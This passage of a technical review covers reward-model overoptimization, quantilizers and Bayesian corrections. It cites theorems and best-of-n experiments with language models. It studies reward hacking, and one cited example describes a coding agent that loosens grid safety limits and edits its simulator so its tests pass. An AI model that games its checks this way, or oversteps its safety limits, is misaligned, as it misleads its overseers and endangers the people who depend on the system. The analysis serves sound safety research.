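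Another commenter used coins to show that a reasonable-looking prior can do worse than chance. Suppose an agent wants a coin that lands heads often. It knows that one coin lands heads 80% of the time. It also has 200 new coins, all of them fair, but it considers every frequency of heads equally likely for each. It flips each new coin five times. Under this prior, a coin that lands heads all five times has an expected frequency of 6/7, or about 86%, so the agent prefers it to the known coin. At least one of the 200 fair coins will almost always land heads all five times. The agent therefore chooses the 80% coin only about 0.17% of the time, less often than the 0.5% it would achieve by picking a coin at random.

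The first commenter correctly objected that the agent had the wrong prior for fair coins. In this case the agent could discover the mistake, because a thousand flips with about half heads and very few long runs suggest that the new coins are much alike. Empirical Bayes would correct the prior. Smith is worried about options for which nobody has a comparison group like those 200 coins.

GiveWell has since taken a position between the two. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it says its staff don't know whether their adjustments for the optimizer's curse are correct, because they usually don't observe the true values they would need to check. They plan to give more weight to expert opinion, track records and other evidence from outside the model, but say they don't yet know how to do so consistently.

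Philosophers have a similar dispute about the distant effects of ordinary charity. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) describes two responses to the view that one should simply estimate all the effects and choose the option with the highest expected value. Hilary Greaves called this view the "sceptical response" and thought it might be correct in the end, while Andreas Mogensen called it naive. Both explored imprecise credences, in which a person holds a set of probabilities rather than a single one.

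An imprecise credence can leave the choice open. If the designer will say only that large errors affect between 0.1% and 1% of actions, and that these errors are not disastrous, then an action that scores 5.1 has a posterior mean between 1.41 and 2.36, and one that scores 4.3 has a posterior mean between 1.90 and 2.12. The higher-scoring action is better if the error rate is 0.1% but worse if it is 1%. She needs a further rule to decide, and a cautious one would pick the action that scores 4.3. None of this requires a random draw, because she can already use her set of probabilities to identify which scores to distrust.

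### Two theorems about imperfect objectives

Two theory papers from 2026 examine how accurate an objective must be for a very capable agent to maximize it safely. Both reach pessimistic conclusions that depend a good deal on their assumptions.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that learns how the world works and maximizes an objective that its designer fixed beforehand and that depends only on outcomes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance levels of two agents. The first has no information about the world or the designer's wishes and will mostly do little, like a robot with an untrained control program that falls over and lies there. The second understands the world but maximizes an arbitrary objective, so it can change the world drastically.

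In a simple version of their model, 90% of policies have safe results, but only 1% of the outcomes a capable agent could bring about are safe. A policy picked at random is then safe 90% of the time, while an agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective is safe 1% of the time. They illustrate this with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

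Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the objective must contain about the designer's true preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold. The minimum is the product of two factors:

- The first grows as arbitrary objectives get worse, and roughly measures how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome.
- The second is 1/p, where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If p is small, the objective has to cover a great many outcomes, because most of those it marks as safe will be out of reach.

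The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning the value of one gives no information about another. It also assumes that these values are independent of which outcomes the agent can attain. The first assumption is very strong, since people constantly generalize about values. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. According to the paper, this hardly helps if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same worlds, but broad groups, which nearly always have an attainable member, would shrink the second factor a lot.

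Marklund and colleagues suggest that the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes. The formula gives a much smaller figure unless safe outcomes are astronomically rare. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves about one in a million on the same scale, and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about nine billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte. Human comparisons convey at most one bit each, so it would take at least nine billion of them to supply that much information, but a system that also learns from large amounts of text might be able to acquire it.

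The theorem applies even if the objective is a posterior mean, in the sense that each outcome's proxy reward equals its expected true reward given the whole proxy. This is consistent with the proof that no rule beats a correct posterior maximizer, because this objective ignores what the agent later learns about the world, including that ordinary policies tend to be safe. An agent that used everything it knew, with a correct prior, could always choose the best blind policy, so on average it would do at least that well. The theorem is therefore an argument against fixing an error model over outcomes and never revising it. The paper recommends that agents keep learning the designer's preferences as they act.

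A third theorem supports limited optimization. It shows that some proxy, optimized at some strength, beats the best blind policy no matter how few bits the designer can communicate, as long as the blind policies that seem equally good beforehand sometimes differ in actual value. The theorem limits optimization with a KL penalty for moving away from those policies, rather than by sampling from a top fraction. It doesn't provide a way to find the right strength.

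In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that researchers deploy only if its value function passes a test of how closely it agrees with human values. After deployment, the agent's power to optimize grows without limit. The paper examines whether some value function could pass the test and still lead to the worst possible outcome.

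In a finite world where no state is perfect, misjudging a single state is enough to make an agent choose the worst one. One example is a junction with two trains and four possible switch settings. Humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the states, yet it will always choose the crash. In a continuous world, a disastrous value function can be wrong about an arbitrarily small share of states, because it can match human values everywhere except for a narrow spike at the worst state.

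An agent that values all the right things can still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rate. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may serve as many bad meals as possible. The paper proves that this kind of failure can be as bad as the worst state in which nobody could improve one attribute without reducing another.

These proofs show only that bad value functions exist. Cross and colleagues say so, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating how likely a disaster is would require a prior over the value functions that training produces, which is the kind of model the designer lacks here.

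The researchers mention quantilizers as a possible remedy, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose the value function is wrong by more than α in less than a fraction β of the states that the researchers sample, and all values lie between 0 and 1. If the quantilizer's base distribution produces states with the same frequencies as the test, its probability of choosing a badly misjudged state is below β/q. Its expected true value is then at least its expected score minus (α + β/q). With β = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the spike that the maximizer chooses adds at most 0.01 to the gap between the quantilizer's expected score and its expected true value.

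### Signs that an error model lacks credibility

Some warning signs give the designer reason to doubt the error model but little reason to doubt D and k. One is that the best action changes when she varies her prior within the range she finds reasonable. Another is that the agent prefers actions unlike any whose true values she has seen. A D built from human records rarely contains such actions, although a model trained to imitate those records may. A third is that the chosen action would be terrible under a hypothesis that she takes seriously but that other hypotheses outweigh.

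If a posterior maximizer's picks keep falling short of its forecasts, that is also evidence that something is wrong with the model. It doesn't show that k is wrong, because k describes random draws from D. To test k, the designer would have to check some of those draws separately.

Other problems undermine both rules. If nobody observes true values, as GiveWell says of its own estimates, then nobody can measure the average error under D any better than the error of a single action. A long human record helps only with harms that people would have noticed. If the frequency of large errors is estimated from a small sample that contained none, k rests on the same sample, and it could be far too low if the sample missed one very harmful action. If somebody gains from being chosen, k may be out of date as soon as the agent starts work, and so may D if that person can add to it.

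The lack of a credible error model is harder to notice when the same people, using the same assumptions, produce the score, the error model and the judgment that D is acceptable. A harm they have overlooked will then be missing from all three. The quantilizer still can't cause that harm more than 1/q times as often as D does, but nobody knows how often D causes it.

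## Tests with learned reward models

Language models are convenient for testing these ideas because an agent can draw thousands of answers to one question and score them all. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on people's preferences between pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the network until its scores predict these preferences. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%. The reward model's score is the proxy score U, and the answer's actual quality is the true value V.

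Selecting heavily on this score can lower quality because the network also learns traits that only accompany good answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists length, flattery, politeness and formatting among them. An agent that searches thousands of answers for the highest score may find one with these traits in excess and few merits.

### How quality rises and then falls

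Human judgments of millions of answers would cost too much, so most experiments replace people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and researchers train a smaller proxy model on those labels, then compare the two models' scores as selection gets stricter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. Among other methods, they used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

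The average gold score first rose with n and then fell. They fitted the gain over the base model with the curve

gain = d × (α − βd),

where α and β are constants for each proxy and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, which they computed as log n − (n − 1)/n. They chose this curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under this curve, a moderate error in choosing n loses little of the gain. If the peak is at n = 100, using n = 1,000 loses about 8% of the peak gain and using n = 10 loses about 14%. The gain would reach zero at about n = 5 million.

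Gao and colleagues noticed that the shrinkage formula for normal distributions can't explain the fall, because it never assigns a lower expected value to a higher score. The errors must therefore have a different distribution, or another kind of Goodhart failure must be causing the fall.

Heavy-tailed errors are one possible explanation. Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimization method to measure the tails of several reward models, but the results were consistent with light-tailed error. This makes their theorem about KL penalties and heavy tails less worrying for the models they tested, though they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Light-tailed error doesn't rule out a fall in quality, since the errors in the earlier example with rare, very noisy scores were light-tailed too.

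The newest measurements, from September 2026, concern how much extra training data helps. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each trained proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any n.

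This peak gain grew slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and ten trained models are too few to separate the two reliably. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, further tests favored √(log M).

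To show that gains of this size are achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the posterior mean of each answer's gold reward, given all the comparisons. With this proxy, the expected gold score equals the expected proxy score, so relaxing the limit on selection can never lower the expected gold score. The gain levels off when the comparisons provide no more information. A fall in gold score like the one Gao and colleagues measured is therefore evidence that the trained score was not a posterior mean.

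### Best-of-n as a near-quantilizer

Best-of-n can select an answer only if it is among the n draws. The chance that a particular answer y appears at least once is at most n × D(y), where D is the base model's distribution. Best-of-n is therefore at most n times as likely as D to produce any given answer, so its expected hidden cost is at most n × k, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

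Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of D that scores below that answer. This factor rises smoothly to n at the top of the ranking. The quantilizer instead multiplies the probability by n in the top 1/n of the ranking and by zero elsewhere. When n is large, about 37% of best-of-n picks come from below the top 1/n.

Best-of-n thus has a lower average score for the same limit on cost. In the earlier example with scores uniform between 0 and 10 and k = 0.2, the best choice is n = 6, which guarantees about 7.4, while the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 8. The disadvantage disappears if the designer instead knows that the root-mean-square error is at most 0.2. Best-of-26 then guarantees 8.90 and the best quantilizer 8.89, because best-of-n multiplies probability by the full factor of n only for the very top answers.

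At n = 8,192, the limit would allow a rare harm to become 8,192 times as common, so it provides almost no guarantee. These experiments also measure average quality without estimating k, so they show how well near-quantilizers perform but don't test the bound.

### Choosing n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stricter: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper defines the "hacking threshold" as the setting beyond which stricter selection no longer increases true reward, and proposes tuning n to that point. Finding the threshold requires an independent measure of true quality, because the proxy score rises with n in all four cases.

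Another approach changes the selection rule so that a large n does no harm. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking and keeps the best possible statistical performance, when the goal is to beat the base model's answers as often as possible. The variant may be too conservative in practice, according to the paper.

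### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimize a score by retraining the model's weights or by rewriting its standing instructions. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-n for the same improvement. In their setup, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance from the base model, though they suspected this depended on their settings.

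Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares all three ways of optimizing. The comparison contains no new experiments with language models, but it includes a small example with exact numbers. A base model produces five possible outputs, and two different proxies score them:

| Output | Probability under the base model | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
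| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base model's average true reward is 0.31. Proxy A's errors are on rare outputs. Under this proxy, best-of-n raises the true reward to 0.68 at n = 8, but the reward falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as n grows. A stand-in for weight training, which can shift probability freely between outputs, peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40. A stand-in for prompt changes, which can shift probability in only one direction and by a limited amount, ends at 0.60. Proxy B's error is on the most common output, and under this proxy the stand-in for prompt changes ends at 0.04.

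Wahi doesn't include a quantilizer or a posterior maximizer, but we can calculate their results from the same numbers. Under proxy A, a 0.2-quantilizer draws from c, d and e and gets 0.79. A posterior maximizer that uses the correct value for each score always takes c and gets 0.90, while one that shrinks every score by the same fraction takes e and gets 0.10. Under proxy B, any quantilizer with q up to one half takes only a and gets 0.

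The designer could have detected the problem with proxy B from the average-cost bound. If we count only overstatements, k is about 0.02 for proxy A and 0.45 for proxy B. With these values, the best guarantee comes from q = 0.2 for A and from imitating the base model for B.

Distance from the base model gives no such warning. Wahi constructs one shift with a KL divergence of 0.28 and another with only 0.013, and the smaller shift leads to the larger overstatement because it moves probability toward the output that the proxy overrates. Limiting the length of a prompt edit is an even weaker safeguard, since one line of instructions can greatly change a model's behavior. In a real system that Wahi had described earlier, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favored, and the model's precision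 in identifying defects did not change.

### Bayesian reward models

The other remedy is to correct the score. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a proxy of 70 million parameters in the usual way and then fitted an approximate normal posterior around its trained weights. For each answer y, this gives a normal distribution whose mean is the ordinary score r(y) and whose variance Λ(y) tends to be larger for answers unlike the training data. They ranked answers by one of two penalized scores,

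r(y) − c√Λ(y) or r(y) − cΛ(y),

where c is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty.

A language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters scored them. With the baseline, best-of-n using the ordinary score, the gold score began to fall at large n. Both penalties improved results considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better.

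Although the method is Bayesian, its improvement over the baseline came entirely from the penalty. The posterior mean for each answer is r(y), so choosing by posterior mean would give the same answer as the baseline. If the posterior had been right, no penalty could have raised the average gold score, because no rule beats choosing the highest posterior mean. The result therefore suggests that r(y) was too high for answers with a large Λ(y).

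*RewardUQ* (2026) describes a simpler version that puts a normal prior on the weights of a single linear layer. The approximate posterior is again centered on the best-fitting weights. The prior pulls those weights toward zero during fitting, but ranking by posterior mean still gives the same order as ranking by the fitted score.

A penalty and shrinkage can disagree about which option is best. The table in the section on shrinkage has three options with scores of 3, 2.2 and 8 and error standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 4. Shrinkage picks the second. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score puts the third ahead, subtracting two puts the second ahead, and subtracting the variance puts the first ahead. The prior and the error size determine the shrinkage fraction, but somebody has to choose c, ideally by checking the results against true values.

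A penalty also lowers uncertain scores that are already below the prior mean, whereas shrinkage would raise them. This seldom matters in best-of-n, where the winner nearly always scores far above average.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

If developers train several reward models that differ in their random starting points, disagreement between them can reveal uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_m of an ensemble:

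- the average, (r₁ + … + r_m)/m
- the minimum, min(r₁, …, r_m)
- the average minus c times the variance of the scores

The average estimates an answer's reward, and the other two methods add pessimism. The average can still be too high if one ensemble member badly overrates an answer, while the minimum avoids this error as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it.

Suppose each of five ensemble members greatly overrates a different random 1% of answers. Among 1,000 answers, about 49 will be overrated by at least one member, and one of these will usually have the highest average score. The chance that all five members overrate the same answer is about one in ten million, so selecting by the minimum score avoids the problem. But if all five overrate the same ten answers by the same amount, the average and the minimum will both select one of those ten. The variance penalty will also fail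 because the members agree.

Yang and colleagues found that averaging an ensemble did significantly better than using a single reward model. Full ensembles take a lot of memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gives one shared network several output layers and takes the minimum of their scores.

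Sharing a network among ensemble members saves money but may make their errors more alike. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning. Both did better than single reward models when judged by another reward model, and separate pretraining worked better. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate sets of small add-on weights resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate output layers.

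Later work has not clearly overcome this limit. Wahi warns that a panel of different AI judges can still share a taste for long answers or familiar phrases. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward when an ensemble's value estimates disagree or when annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents across nine baselines. But the tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, and the annotators were simulated too. The method also assumes that

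𝔼|U − V| ≤ f(σₘ, σₕ),

where σₘ and σₕ measure disagreement among the models and the annotators, and f increases with both. An error that everyone shares breaks this assumption, because it can be large when both kinds of disagreement are small.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A penalty can be based on how unusual an answer is rather than on disagreement. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted a constant multiple of its squared prediction error from the reward score. This can catch an error that all reward models share if the error occurs on unusual answers. It would not help with Wahi's proxy B, where the overrated output is the most common one.

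They used a language model of 3 billion parameters and took true value to be whether an answer was correct, so their test didn't need a gold model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

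| Test | Reward score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K and much of it on BigBench-Hard, but on the two tests outside its training data, the penalty worked better without the reward score. A posterior maximizer would have ignored an uninformative score on those two tests, but only if its error model showed that the score had become uninformative.

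Yu and colleagues' measure is not a posterior variance either. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely, but most of them gave lower accuracy, apparently because they predicted unusual answers too well. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer ignored the required format.

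### Correcting the score or limiting the selection

No published experiment seems to run both a posterior maximizer and a quantilizer on the same language model outputs. The closest substitutes are penalized scores for the maximizer and best-of-n with a small n for the quantilizer, and Yu and colleagues' table allows a rough comparison of the two.

On GSM8K, selecting answers by the penalized score at n = 512 gave the right answer 81.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the uncorrected score at its best n. The uncorrected score at its best n did better on MATH-500 (11.5% against 10.1%) and BigBench-Hard (17.3% against 11.0%). Correcting the score therefore beat limiting n only where the penalty had relevant training data. The comparison somewhat favors limiting n, because finding the best n required knowing the right answers.

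Yu and colleagues prefer correcting the score. They point out that Huang and colleagues' method, which limits how far selection moves from the base model, prevents the fall in quality but struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They argue that such methods are too conservative because they treat good and bad unusual answers alike. Block is an author of both papers, so the criticism comes partly from someone who helped develop the method.

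All these tests score methods by their average result. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem scores zero however wrong it is, so no single pick can lower the average much. The tests are therefore unlikely to show the benefit of a rule that protects against rare disasters.

A direct comparison would not be hard to run, because Aouad and colleagues' test set already has proxy and gold scores for 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. A researcher could use half of the prompts to learn how the expected gold score depends on the proxy score and to choose q. She could then use the other half to compare the answer that has the highest expected gold score with a random draw from the top fraction q. Repeating the test on prompts from another subject would show how well each rule works when its estimates no longer fit.
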